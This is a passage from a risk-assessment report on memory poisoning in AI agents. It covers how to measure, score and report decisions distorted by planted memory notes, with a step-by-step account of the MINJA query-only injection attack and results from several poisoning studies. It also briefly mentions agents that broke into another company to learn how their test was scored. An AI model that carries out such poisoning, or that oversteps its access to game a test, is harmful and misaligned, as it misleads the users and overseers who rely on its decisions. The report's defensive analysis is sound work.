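GPT-4o-mini is the better example of a hidden attack. Its wrongful denials in Region B rose 3.5 times, but its overall accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, which a manager could easily dismiss as a temporary dip. Claude's drop from a perfect score would be easier to notice.

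The sample is very small, however. All the Region B rates are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that only eight applicants there were eligible. If so, GPT-4o-mini's wrongful denials in the region rose from two to seven, while its errors across all 80 claims rose from six to eight. It must then have made three fewer errors elsewhere, perhaps by chance, and this drop partly hid the harm in the total.

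Second-hand accounts of this experiment need checking. RaftLabs' *A single poisoned memory entry can corrupt an AI agent at scale*, a software company's blog post, places the false note at claim 11 of 250, but 250 is the size of the whole dataset. Its opening summary also combines results from different experiments, pairing the 88.9% denial rate with accuracy that "appeared normal". The paper itself has a similar problem. In a passage about attacks that don't visibly damage the agent's accuracy, it projects about 8,900 wrongful denials a month for a large benefits office, but that figure uses the 88.9% rate from an attack that did severe, visible damage.

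To find a targeted attack, the purchasing firm should break its results down by supplier, product category and contract size, and check which suppliers gained from the flipped decisions. If it checks dozens of groups, a few will look suspicious by chance. It can guard against this by choosing the groups before the test, or by checking any surprising result on new cases.

### Whether the effects build up over sessions

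In MemoryDojo's task sequences, the agent reads the planted text once, usually in the first session, and then continues with ordinary work. Yang and colleagues record the share of later tasks in which the attacker's objective occurs, and the share of task sequences in which it occurs in at least one later task.

The following results come from 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, each within one type of work, such as banking or travel. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Luna.

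| Memory system | Planted text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

Systems can rank differently on the last two columns. The attack affected fewer sequences with Letta than with Graphiti, but about twice as many tasks. Apparently, once the attack succeeded with Letta it kept recurring, while with Graphiti it was more sporadic. A firm that reports only one of these figures can't distinguish a single bad purchase from a long run of them.

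In A-MEM, the planted text spread into new or rewritten entries in about 40% of the sessions that retrieved any of it. That figure rose to 63% when the researchers used a language model to tailor the text to the memory system.

But the share of bad decisions did not rise steadily as contaminated entries increased. In longer sequences of up to 60 sessions, which mixed several types of work, four of the five systems had a lower share of affected tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. The share stayed at around 15% with Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the prompt. The total number of bad decisions still grows as long as the share is above zero.

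The attack was also much weaker when the memory already held a long history. After the researchers loaded about 48 ordinary conversations, the attack affected between 0% and 5.3% of later tasks, because the planted text competed with more entries in each search. With Memora, where the share was 5.3%, the attack still affected 45% of the sequences at least once. The purchasing firm should therefore run its test on a copy of the assistant's real memory, because an empty one would probably exaggerate the flip rate.

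Dwell time is a useful measure because even a low rate of distorted decisions can do considerable damage over a long period. The purchasing assistant makes about 100 recommendations a month, so each month of delay gives the note about 100 more chances to affect one. Many of those recommendations will be in categories the supplier doesn't serve, so the firm should count the ones for which the assistant retrieved the note, if its logs allow. If the firm doesn't know when the assistant saved the note, it can give a range that starts at the last backup that doesn't contain the note. It should record the removal date separately from the discovery date, because the assistant can keep using the note after the firm discovers it.

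### When no answer is clearly correct

The welfare agent had a rule to follow, so the researchers could mark each decision right or wrong. Purchasing decisions are harder to mark because two competent buyers might choose different suppliers for good reasons. The flip rate still works because it only measures how often decisions changed. The firm needs another standard to judge whether a change did harm.

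The firm can start with limits that any acceptable recommendation must meet, such as a maximum price or a delivery date. Wu and colleagues did this with their users' risk limits, though even these could be defined in more than one way. Claude's rate of unsuitable steps under the full attack was 92.6% when they used the risk tolerance that investors had stated, but 64.8% when they inferred it from the stocks those investors had chosen. The firm should therefore set its standard before it sees the results.

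When a case passes the limits, a buyer who hasn't used the assistant can compare the clean and poisoned recommendations without knowing which is which. If the buyer has no preference, the note influenced the decision but may not have harmed the firm.

The direction of the flips is useful evidence too. Flips that happen by chance should go towards a given supplier about as often as away from it. If nearly all the flips favour the supplier named in the note, the firm has good evidence of influence, even if nobody can say which offers were best.

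### When the clean state is lost

The invented test needs a clean copy of the memory. A firm that discovers a poisoned note months later may not have one, and it might delete the note and assume the rest is clean.

*StateWise* (2026) shows why this can fail. It tested 150 cases with a correct memory record, a corrupted version, and the record deleted. On the main measure of task outcomes, agents scored 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with none, only modestly better than with the corrupted version. Deleting the false record stopped it from misleading the agent but didn't restore the true one. The purchasing assistant's note was an addition, so deleting it should come closer to restoring the original state, unless the software has merged the note with a genuine entry about the supplier.

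A backup from before the first suspicious entry is usually a better starting point. Some decisions will flip only because the backup lacks what the assistant has legitimately learned since, such as a buyer's new payment terms. If the firm has provenance records, it can restore the later entries that came from its own staff. The firm can also run the test twice, with the backup and then with the current memory minus the suspect entries. Similar flip rates would make the estimate more credible. If the rates differ widely, the firm should report both.

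How much an auditor can repair depends on how far the poisoning has spread. *MemAudit* (2026) tests a method for finding poisoned entries after the fact. It reports that the method fully suppressed an attack at contamination levels of 10% and 15% but broke down at 24% and above, where the false entries supported one another and no longer stood out. The researchers suggest rolling back the whole memory in such cases. The exact thresholds may not apply to other systems.

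If there is no usable backup, the firm can rerun past requests with an empty memory, but the result will mix the effect of the poison with the effect of losing every legitimate preference. Recording the flip rate as unknown is better than entering zero.

The firm can avoid most of this trouble by testing the assistant before anything goes wrong. *Utility Under Attack* first tested its unpoisoned memory on 500 questions. Overall accuracy was 86% but ranged from 76.7% to 100% depending on the type of question, so an investigator without those figures could have mistaken an ordinary weakness for the result of an attack. The purchasing firm could keep a similar baseline by saving its 200 cases, the clean results and a copy of the memory. It would need to repeat the clean runs whenever the model or the memory software changes, because an update can also flip decisions.

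## Scoring likelihood and impact

An excess flip rate of 19 percentage points measures how strongly one note distorts the purchasing assistant's decisions. To rank this risk against the others in its register, the firm also has to estimate how often a poisoned note is likely to reach the assistant's memory and what the distorted decisions would cost.

Some popular scores measure only the severity of a flaw, meaning how much damage an attacker could do through it. Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and what the organisation uses the system for. The same weakness in agent memory may be equally severe in an assistant that orders printer paper and in one that helps choose drugs for a hospital, but the hospital faces a far greater risk.

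### Impact levels and matrices

FIPS 199, the US federal standard, has the analyst rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. A rating is low for a limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals, moderate for a serious effect, and high for a severe or catastrophic one. The purchasing assistant's memory might have these ratings:

$$\{(\text{confidentiality, low}),\ (\text{integrity, moderate}),\ (\text{availability, low})\}$$

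Under FIPS 199, a wrong decision counts as a loss of integrity, and the number of records exposed doesn't affect that rating. An analyst can still rate the impact too low by looking at the altered file instead of its effects. One sentence about a supplier looks trivial, but the assistant that reads it advises on contracts worth 48 million euros a year. FIPS 199 covers only impact, so the firm has to add likelihood itself.

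Many registers do this with a matrix, which has likelihood on one side and impact on the other. Since a scale of lost records or downtime would give the planted note no impact, the firm should describe each level in terms of decisions as well. The following wording is only a suggestion:

| Impact | Typical wording for breaches and outages | Wording for wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Few records, or an hour offline | Staff can reverse the decisions cheaply |
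| Moderate | Thousands of records, or a day offline | The firm must reopen contracts or claims and bears a noticeable loss |
| High | Millions of records, or a week offline | Somebody loses care, income or safety, or nobody can undo the decision |

Even with better wording, each cell covers a wide range. Suppose one cell covers risks that occur 0.1 to 0.5 times a year and cost 50,000 to 500,000 euros each time (invented figures). The average yearly loss from a risk in that cell could be anywhere from 5,000 to 250,000 euros. A risk that costs 600,000 euros once in ten years would get a higher impact rating than any risk in the cell, although its average yearly loss is only 60,000 euros.

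### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Hardware and software vendors first developed it to rate severity uniformly, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. FIRST, a non-profit that supports computer incident response teams, now manages the system.

The Base score describes the flaw itself, including how hard it is to exploit and what it can damage. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the Base score alone to assess risk. A firm can add Threat metrics, which account for known attacks, and Environmental metrics, which describe its own systems. FIRST considers the combined result "much closer" to risk.

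FIRST's severity scores reflect expert rankings and should not be read as amounts of loss. FIRST's working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and asked experts which sets were more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method used to rank chess players from their results. Five members of the group marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical, and the group averaged their answers. A score of 8 therefore means that the experts considered a flaw worse than one with a score of 4, but it does not mean that the flaw is twice as bad.

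The analyst rates the loss of integrity from a wrong decision separately for the vulnerable system, which here is the assistant, and for any "subsequent system" that the attack affects. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, subsequent systems can include human safety. The firm's ordering software would also count if the false recommendation changed its orders.

The CVSS score will be too low if the analyst rates the integrity impact as low because only one sentence was altered. The firm has to correct the impact rating itself. Marking integrity as especially important in the Environmental metrics won't raise the score, because the default already assumes the highest importance. The optional CVSS labels for safety and for how well a system recovers don't affect the score either. The score also doesn't account for the number of decisions, so an assistant that makes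 12 recommendations a year can score the same as one that makes 1,200.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS Base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The current version is 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formula is:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[C + (10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right]\times M$$

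*C* is the CVSS score, so 10 − *C* is how far that score is below the maximum. *F* is the sum of the scores for ten features of the agent, such as autonomy, tool access and lasting memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* runs from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one that criminals already use, with a default of 0.97. *M* is 1 if defences are weak or untested and falls to 0.67 if they are strong.

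Three of OWASP's worked examples come close to decision-integrity harm:

| Example | CVSS | AIVSS | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 7.1 | The assistant gives inaccurate results |
| An employee poisons the documents that a public relations agent searches | 5.8 | 8.9 | The agent leaks internal data |
| Malware feeds false readings to a water treatment agent | 6.9 | 9.2 | The agent shuts off a city's water and starts decontamination |

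The CVSS score of 2.1 shows how easily an analyst can underrate a wrong decision. OWASP calls the impact low because the assistant only gives inaccurate results, but OWASP doesn't consider what users do with those results. AIVSS raises the score to 7.1 because of the assistant's memory, its use of natural language and similar features. The higher score may be right, but it still doesn't reflect any harm to users.

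The memory example has a high integrity rating, but the harm it describes is a data leak. The water example is the closest match to a distorted decision, since the agent acts wrongly on false data and no data leaves the system. OWASP scores it as having no effect on subsequent systems, although a city loses its water. FIRST's definition counts the danger to residents as such an effect, so the score of 6.9 looks too low.

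To try the formula on the purchasing assistant, an analyst could give 1 each for natural language and lasting memory, and 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability and opacity. Autonomy gets 0 because a buyer signs every contract. *F* is then 4. Starting from OWASP's 2.1 for inaccurate results, with the default values of *T* and *M*, the score is:

$$2.1 + 7.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.97 \approx 5.2$$

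This score falls in the medium band. Starting from the 5.8 in the memory example instead gives 7.4, which is high. That baseline assumes an insider attack, so it isn't a perfect match either, but the comparison shows how much the AIVSS score depends on the CVSS rating it was supposed to improve.

AIVSS also moves most risks towards the top of the scale. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, three are critical under CVSS and seven under AIVSS. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equal and never to average them, so a firm would have many risks tied for the top rank.

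The formula does help with choosing a response. When the agent's features add more to the score than the original flaw does, as in the 5.2 example, OWASP advises restricting the agent before patching the flaw. The purchasing firm could stop its assistant from saving anything it reads on suppliers' pages.

### From laboratory attacks to likelihood

Published attack rates are tempting figures to put in a likelihood column. A well-known attack called MINJA shows why a firm shouldn't do this. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, studied an attacker who is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker never touches the memory directly:

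1. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now under patient B.
2. The agent answers from B's records and saves the exchange as an example for later.
3. The attacker repeats the request with shorter and shorter versions of the claim. The agent keeps giving the same wrong answer because it copies its saved examples.
4. A clinician later asks about patient A. The agent retrieves the saved exchanges and uses B's data.

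On average, MINJA got agents to produce the planted reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and then for 76.8% of other users' requests. The attack made an online shopping agent choose a different product from the one a user had asked about in 77.4% of tests with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o. The purchasing assistant does similar work, but a supplier with a web page has no account to send it requests from.

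These agents began with little or no memory of genuine work. Dong and colleagues also varied how many ordinary requests other users sent. As the number rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate against one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on the shopping site it barely changed.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) retested MINJA on a health records agent. In some tests, they first gave the agent six genuine memories, two of them about the patient the attacker had targeted. They also varied how many memories the agent retrieved for each question.

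| Test conditions | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, up to 3 memories retrieved | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six genuine memories, up to 3 retrieved | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine memories, up to 5 retrieved | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six genuine memories, up to 10 retrieved | 38% | 27.27% |

The genuine memories competed with the planted ones for retrieval, as in Yang and colleagues' tests. Retrieving more memories brought back some of the planted ones. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records.

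That may be too optimistic. The new tests used one pair of patients and one question, and the attacker sent only two to four planted prompts. Dong and colleagues' attacker had 15 different requests for each target and repeated each one with progressively shorter claims. The weaker attack in the new tests may therefore explain some of the difference between the studies. Both studies found that genuine memories can hinder an attack, but the size of the effect varies between systems. Both also relied mainly on models from 2023 and 2024, so their attack rates are useful as a historical record.

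Even a perfect laboratory rate would not be a yearly probability, because it describes what happens once somebody attacks. The firm needs to know how often somebody will:

$$\text{events per year} = \text{attempts per year} \times \text{share of attempts that get stored}$$

An attack that rarely succeeds can cause more events than one that usually does, if it is attempted more often. An attack that is stored 98% of the time but attempted once in ten years causes about 0.1 events a year, while one that is stored 5% of the time but attempted every week causes 2.6. Microsoft's count of promotional prompts shows that companies do attempt such attacks, but it doesn't measure how many reach any one firm.

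The right rate for this calculation is the share that gets stored, not the share that changes the agent's behaviour, because the firm's flip rate already measures the effect on behaviour. Counting that effect again in the frequency would understate the loss.

A clean history is only weak evidence that events are rare. Suppose the firm had searched its assistant's memory thoroughly for two years and found nothing. If events happen independently at a steady rate, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about 3/2, or 1.5 events a year. A firm that hadn't searched thoroughly could rule out even less. Research is little help in estimating the rate, since most of it concerns whether attacks work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covered 274 papers and found few measures other than attack success rate that allow comparison across studies.

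Defences should lower the estimate only if the firm has tested them. Sunil and colleagues tried a filter that gives each new memory a trust score between 0 and 1. Running on GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 memories it checked, which would leave the agent with no memories to use. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 memories, all with a perfect score, and 54 of the 82 contained the attacker's instructions. These results support OWASP's default of assuming that defences are weak until an assessor has evidence that they work.

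### The yearly loss from the planted note

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. Analysts usually enter a range for each quantity and have a computer simulate thousands of possible years. FAIR separates the organisation's direct losses from those that follow when customers, regulators or courts react.

A bad purchasing decision fits this method well, because FAIR doesn't require a breach or an outage. The estimate will still be too low if the analyst takes the size of the loss from data on breaches, where costs often depend on the number of records. The firm should estimate what its decisions are worth:

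$$\text{yearly loss} = F \times D \times e \times a \times L$$

All the inputs for the purchasing firm are invented, including the test behind the flip rate:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| *F*, poisoning events a year | 0.2 |
| *D*, decisions before discovery, at 100 a month for three months | 300 |
| *e*, excess flip rate | 0.19 |
| *a*, share of changed recommendations that buyers act on | 0.5 |
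| *L*, mean loss on each of these decisions | 4,000 euros |

The note changes about 57 recommendations (300 × 0.19) before the firm finds it. Buyers act on half of them, or 28.5, and lose 4,000 euros on each, for a total of 114,000 euros. One such event every five years costs an average of 22,800 euros a year. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Case | Loss per event | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
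| Main estimate | 114,000 euros | 22,800 euros |
| Flip rate at the low end of the test interval, 12.9 points | 77,400 euros | 15,480 euros |
| Flip rate at the high end, 25.1 points | 150,600 euros | 30,120 euros |
| Firm finds the note within one month | 38,000 euros | 7,600 euros |
| Assistant buys without a buyer's approval, so *a* is 1 | 228,000 euros | 45,600 euros |

The interval from 77,400 to 150,600 euros reflects only the limited number of test cases. The frequency is much less certain. If it could be anywhere from one event in 20 years to one a year, the average yearly loss could be between 5,700 and 114,000 euros. Running more paired tests would hardly narrow that range.

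*D* must cover the same mix of purchases as the test, or the flip rate won't apply to it. *L* is an average over all the changed decisions that buyers act on, including those that turn out to be harmless. The firm can estimate it by comparing each contract with the one it would otherwise have signed. The formula also treats the inputs as unrelated. If buyers check large contracts more carefully, the poisoned recommendations that get through will tend to be for small ones, and the estimate will be too high.

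Investigation, legal advice and repairs to the memory cost extra.

### Harms that an average conceals

Money is a poor measure of the harm from some wrong decisions. In the welfare experiment by Hossain and colleagues, a false policy note made an agent deny benefits to eligible families. The office would save money on every wrongful denial, so a formula that counted only the office's costs would show a gain. A better estimate would stop the calculation before *L* and count people instead of money. It would also replace the flip rate with the rise in wrongful denials, since a flip can also turn a denial into an approval.

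The count still gives the same weight to a family that waits a week for its money and one that loses its home. For care, benefits and safety, the register should describe the worst plausible harm as well as the number of people affected. If one false memory swaps one patient for another, as in MINJA, and a clinician prescribes the wrong drug as a result, the impact could be high under FIPS 199 even if only one patient is affected, because the standard counts loss of life as severe or catastrophic harm.

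An average annual loss also doesn't show whether errors arrive together. Suppose another firm's buyers make ordinary mistakes that lead to 5.7 bad contracts a year at 4,000 euros each. That firm also loses 22,800 euros a year on average, but the amount is fairly predictable. At a steady rate of 0.2 poisoning events a year, the purchasing firm has no poisoning in about 82% of years, but each event costs it 114,000 euros at once. A small firm may survive the regular losses from mistakes more easily than one large loss from poisoning.

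Sharing a memory makes it more likely that several departments will be affected in the same year. If five departments each had their own assistant and faced unrelated attacks at the same rate, the chance of all five being attacked in the same year would be about 1 in 5,000. If they share a memory and one poisoned note affects them all, the chance is about 18%. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, so a register that lists only averages won't show the difference.

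The firm would need a person or an independent system to approve irreversible actions beforehand, because monthly checks can come too late. Finding the note after one month instead of three cuts the purchasing loss by two-thirds, because most of the bad contracts have yet to happen. But about one in every 10.5 recommendations is both changed and acted on (1 ÷ (0.19 × 0.5)), so at 100 recommendations a month the first bad contract comes after about three days on average. If that first decision releases a payment that nobody can recover, or shuts off a city's water, a monthly check won't prevent the harm.

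### Counting each loss once

A single poisoned memory can both leak data and distort decisions. If the register has one row for data theft and another for distorted decisions, such as wrong purchases, and each includes the full cost of the investigation, the total counts that cost twice. The rows should refer to the same event and divide the losses between them. Money lost on bad contracts belongs in the decision row, and the cost of notifying people whose data leaked belongs in the theft row. The firm can put shared costs, such as the investigation, in either row but not both.

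The register also needs to avoid double-counting frequency. Two rows at 0.2 events a year look like 0.4 separate events, when there may be only 0.2 events with two consequences each. Severity can be double-counted too. OWASP's memory example has a single score that covers both damage to integrity and a leak, so a firm that copied the score into both rows would count each harm twice.

### Bands or sums

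The best argument for simple bands such as low, medium and high is that the most important input, how often a firm of a given size will suffer memory poisoning, is a guess. Nobody can yet estimate it from published data, so a figure like 22,800 euros looks far more certain than it is. Bands are quick to assign, and they let assessors compare a denied medical treatment with a bad contract without putting a price on either. OWASP is also developing a decision tree method that uses questions about a flaw to choose an action, without needing a precise number.

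The argument for sums is that bands can't show whether a defence is worth its price. Suppose a monitoring service costs 40,000 euros a year and would let the firm find a poisoned note in one month instead of three (also invented figures). It would save 76,000 euros per event (114,000 − 38,000). At 0.2 events a year, that is 15,200 euros, so the service costs more than it saves on this risk. The firm can also work backwards to the frequency at which the service would pay for itself:

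$$\frac{40{,}000}{76{,}000} \approx 0.53 \text{ events a year}$$

To make this decision, the firm only needs to judge whether it expects more than about one event every two years, which its security staff can sensibly debate without knowing the exact frequency. Sums are therefore worth calculating even with poor data, provided staff record the range in the register and mark which inputs are guesses. Bands are still better for ranking harms to people, and for any risk whose frequency staff can't agree on to within a factor of about ten.

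## Checking governance frameworks and reporting duties

The planted note in the invented example costs the purchasing firm about 114,000 euros per event, but whether the firm has to report the event depends on other facts, such as what business it is in, what the AI system does, whether somebody altered personal data, and who was harmed. Voluntary frameworks create no duty to report, so it is more useful to check whether a firm that followed them would find and correct its bad decisions.

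A second invented case helps because some laws protect people more than they protect a firm's money. A benefits office in an EU country uses an agent to assess claims for housing support. An outsider plants a false policy note in the agent's memory through a document it reads. Over two months, the agent recommends refusing 40 eligible families, and a caseworker signs each refusal. Nobody copies a claimant's file, and the service never goes down.

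### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of security outcomes, grouped under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. A profile selects and ranks those outcomes for one setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as NIST IR 8596, is a draft profile for AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The planted note falls under securing AI systems.

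The December 2025 text is an early draft that NIST published to get comments before writing a first full public draft. It received more than 1,400 comments, and many commenters wanted more about agents. In May 2026, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) set out three ways to respond. NIST could add a separate section on agents, mention them throughout, or add material only where agents raise distinct problems. NIST preferred the last option and listed examples of what it might add. Several bear on the planted note:

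| Function | What NIST suggested | Effect on the planted note |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Human review of high-impact or irreversible actions; transaction limits | Small, since a buyer already signs every contract |
| Protect | Treat all external content as untrusted | Could stop the note at the start, if the assistant reliably does so |
| Detect | Log prompts, retrieved content, tool calls and approvals | Shows which recommendations used the note |
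| Respond | Playbooks for prompt injection, instruction hijacking, data theft and other incidents | Covers the route, but not the altered memory |
| Recover | Roll back, revalidate the agent's behaviour, and test the repair before restarting it | Cleans up the assistant, but leaves the signed contracts in place |

NIST mentions memory poisoning only in the open questions, as an example of a risk to long-running agents, and not in the list of playbooks. It also did not suggest a step for reviewing the decisions an agent had already made. The purchasing firm could restore its assistant's memory, test the assistant thoroughly, put it back to work, and still have about 28 bad contracts in force.

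The lists were examples for a meeting and shouldn't be treated as NIST's final position, and "rollback" could include undoing an agent's actions as well as restoring its software. But software can't undo a signed contract or a family's eviction. Somebody has to find the affected decisions and reopen them, and staff following a playbook under pressure may not think of this unless it is written down. The logs NIST suggested under Detect would make the review much easier, because the firm could list every recommendation for which the assistant had retrieved the note.

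NIST had not published a later draft by mid-November 2026. The project page, now called NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September directed US agencies to use in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The older documents keep their titles, so finding a new draft may require searching under both names.

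### Controls for agents come last

The profile describes outcomes, while NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue lists specific safeguards. NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to AI, including one for agents working alone or together.

In its January outline, NIST (2026) placed the agent overlay last in the release order. It planned to publish public drafts of an introduction and the predictive AI overlay by the third US fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. As of its 20 October update, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed only a concept paper and the January outline, so the work appeared to be behind schedule.

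The outline does give some idea of what an agent overlay might contain. One of its two example systems screens job applicants' CVs, which is close to the recruiter's system described earlier, except that this one predicts a candidate's success and has no agent memory. Among the controls NIST proposed are:

- SI-07, which checks software and information for unauthorised changes. If this only means checksums, the planted note passes.
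- SI-10, which validates inputs. An enhancement restricts inputs to trusted sources, but an assistant that compares suppliers has to read what suppliers write.
- SR-04, which records provenance. A firm that extended this to individual memories could see that the note came from a supplier's page.

Provenance is the most promising of the three for agent memory, but the catalogue applies it mainly to system components and their data. The purchasing firm would have to decide for itself that this includes a saved note.

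NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to the attacks in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, which has no code for poisoned memory. An agent overlay based only on that edition could easily omit this attack. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the taxonomy that may fix this, because it includes an index of attacks on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

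The outline also assumes that the organisation has already rated its system "moderate" under FIPS 199 and put the matching controls in place. That rating suits the purchasing assistant, but the benefits office might reasonably rate the loss of integrity as high and would then need stronger controls than the overlay assumes.

### An attack or a malfunction?

NIST is also revising its advice on responding to incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report covers both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST may divide its main incident guide, SP 800-61, in the same way, with a Part A for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B for the rest.

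Part B is justified because, as MeriTalk explains, a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. But decision-integrity harm starts as an attack and ends as a bad decision, so it would fall into both parts. If separate teams handle the two parts, the security team may close the case once it has removed the note, and the team that deals with bad decisions may never hear of it. The benefits office could avoid this by requiring the security team to give the other team a list of affected claims before closing the case.

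The office also shouldn't assume that Part B will cover every costly mistake. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, slides from the May workshop, describes the second stream of work as covering harm, "particularly to national security and public safety", and a bad purchasing contract doesn't fall under either of those.

In October, NIST and two other US agencies published a separate set of practices that excludes the planted note by definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the new term "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An attacker's instruction counts as an instruction, so actions caused by a prompt injection aren't primarily control incidents. The earlier example of agents that break into another company to learn how their test is scored does qualify, although it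 isn't a decision-integrity harm. The two categories overlap very little, and a register with "control incident" as its only AI category would miss the planted note.

The exclusion is less of a problem because the US Code defines a cybersecurity incident to include an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity of information or an information system. The supplier's hidden instruction fits this definition if "integrity" has its broader meaning.

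### ISO/IEC standards

International standards give the broader meaning more support. The 2018 edition of ISO/IEC 27000, which sets the vocabulary for a family of information security standards, defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness". An unearned claim that a supplier is the trusted choice is inaccurate, even if its checksum matches. A firm certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard in that family, must assess the risk of losing integrity for information within the scope it has chosen to protect. The planted note is therefore covered if that scope includes agent memory. A firm that listed its information assets before it bought the assistant may have left agent memory out.

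ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the equivalent standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it has to assess the risks of its AI systems and, separately, their effects on individuals and society. The second assessment suits the benefits office well because it doesn't depend on what the office loses. The standard's controls include event logs, data provenance, and a plan for telling users about incidents. None of them is specific to agent memory. A certificate shows only that an auditor found the management process in order.

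ISO/IEC 27090, which will give more specific guidance on security threats to AI systems, was still a draft in 2025. None of these standards requires an organisation to report anything to a regulator.

### Alteration of personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, can require a report even if no data was stolen. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration, or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the organisation to tell the people affected too.

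The purchasing firm has nothing to report here because the note is about a company, and the GDPR protects information about living people. If the assistant had saved the note as a named buyer's preference, it would be false personal data about an employee. The risk to her would be small, so the firm would only need to keep an internal record of the breach.

The benefits case is harder. The false policy note isn't personal data either, because it names no claimant, but the agent's conclusions went into 40 families' files, and "not eligible" is information about a person. The better reading is that a breach of security led to the alteration of personal data, since an unauthorised instruction changed each claimant's status from "pending" to "refused". One could argue instead that the attacker altered a rule and the office then created new, incorrect records, but the GDPR says "leading to", which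 doesn't require the attacker to have edited the file directly.

On that reading, the office must notify the authority, and probably the families too, because losing housing support is a serious risk. The 72 hours run from when the office becomes aware of the breach, so two months of undetected poisoning don't by themselves make the notice late. The office can also send a first notice and supply the number of families later. An unnecessary notice does little harm, so the office should probably send one within the 72 hours even if it is still unsure what "alteration" covers.

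In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring these notices only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours to file them. The benefits case would very likely still qualify as high-risk, but the office should check which version of the rules is in force.

### Integrity criteria for financial firms under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses in the EU since 17 January 2025. It requires them to report major incidents involving their computer systems. The purchasing firm and the benefits office are not financial businesses, so they don't have to report under DORA.

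DORA is still worth a closer look, because its detailed rules come nearer to describing a planted note than most. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 counts an unauthorised change that makes data inaccurate or incomplete as a loss of integrity. It also has a separate test for authenticity, which is whether the incident compromised the trustworthiness of the data's source. An incident is major if it affects critical services and also does one of the following:

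- It involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may lead to data losses.
- It passes at least two thresholds from a list. One is harm to data that damages the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with the law. Another is costs above 100,000 euros. Others concern the number of clients affected, reputation, duration and geographical spread.

If a bank owned the purchasing assistant, it probably wouldn't have to report the attack, but it should write down why. The 114,000 euros looks large enough to pass the cost threshold but may not count towards it, because the costs that the regulation lists include staff time, customer compensation and legal advice, and don't clearly include overpaying a supplier. Choosing an office furniture supplier isn't a critical service. The bank might still have to treat the attack as affecting critical services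 if it counted as malicious access to the bank's systems, but the supplier only published a web page and never logged in.

An AI investment adviser is a better candidate for a major incident. If an attacker fed false risk scores to a bank's stock-picking agent, as Wu and colleagues did in an experiment, the bank could give cautious clients unsuitable advice. Investment advice needs a licence, which makes it a critical service under these rules. Unsuitable advice can break the law, which would meet the threshold for harm to data. The bank would then need to meet only one more threshold, such as having more than 10% of the service's clients affected. It must send a first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

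### The EU AI Act

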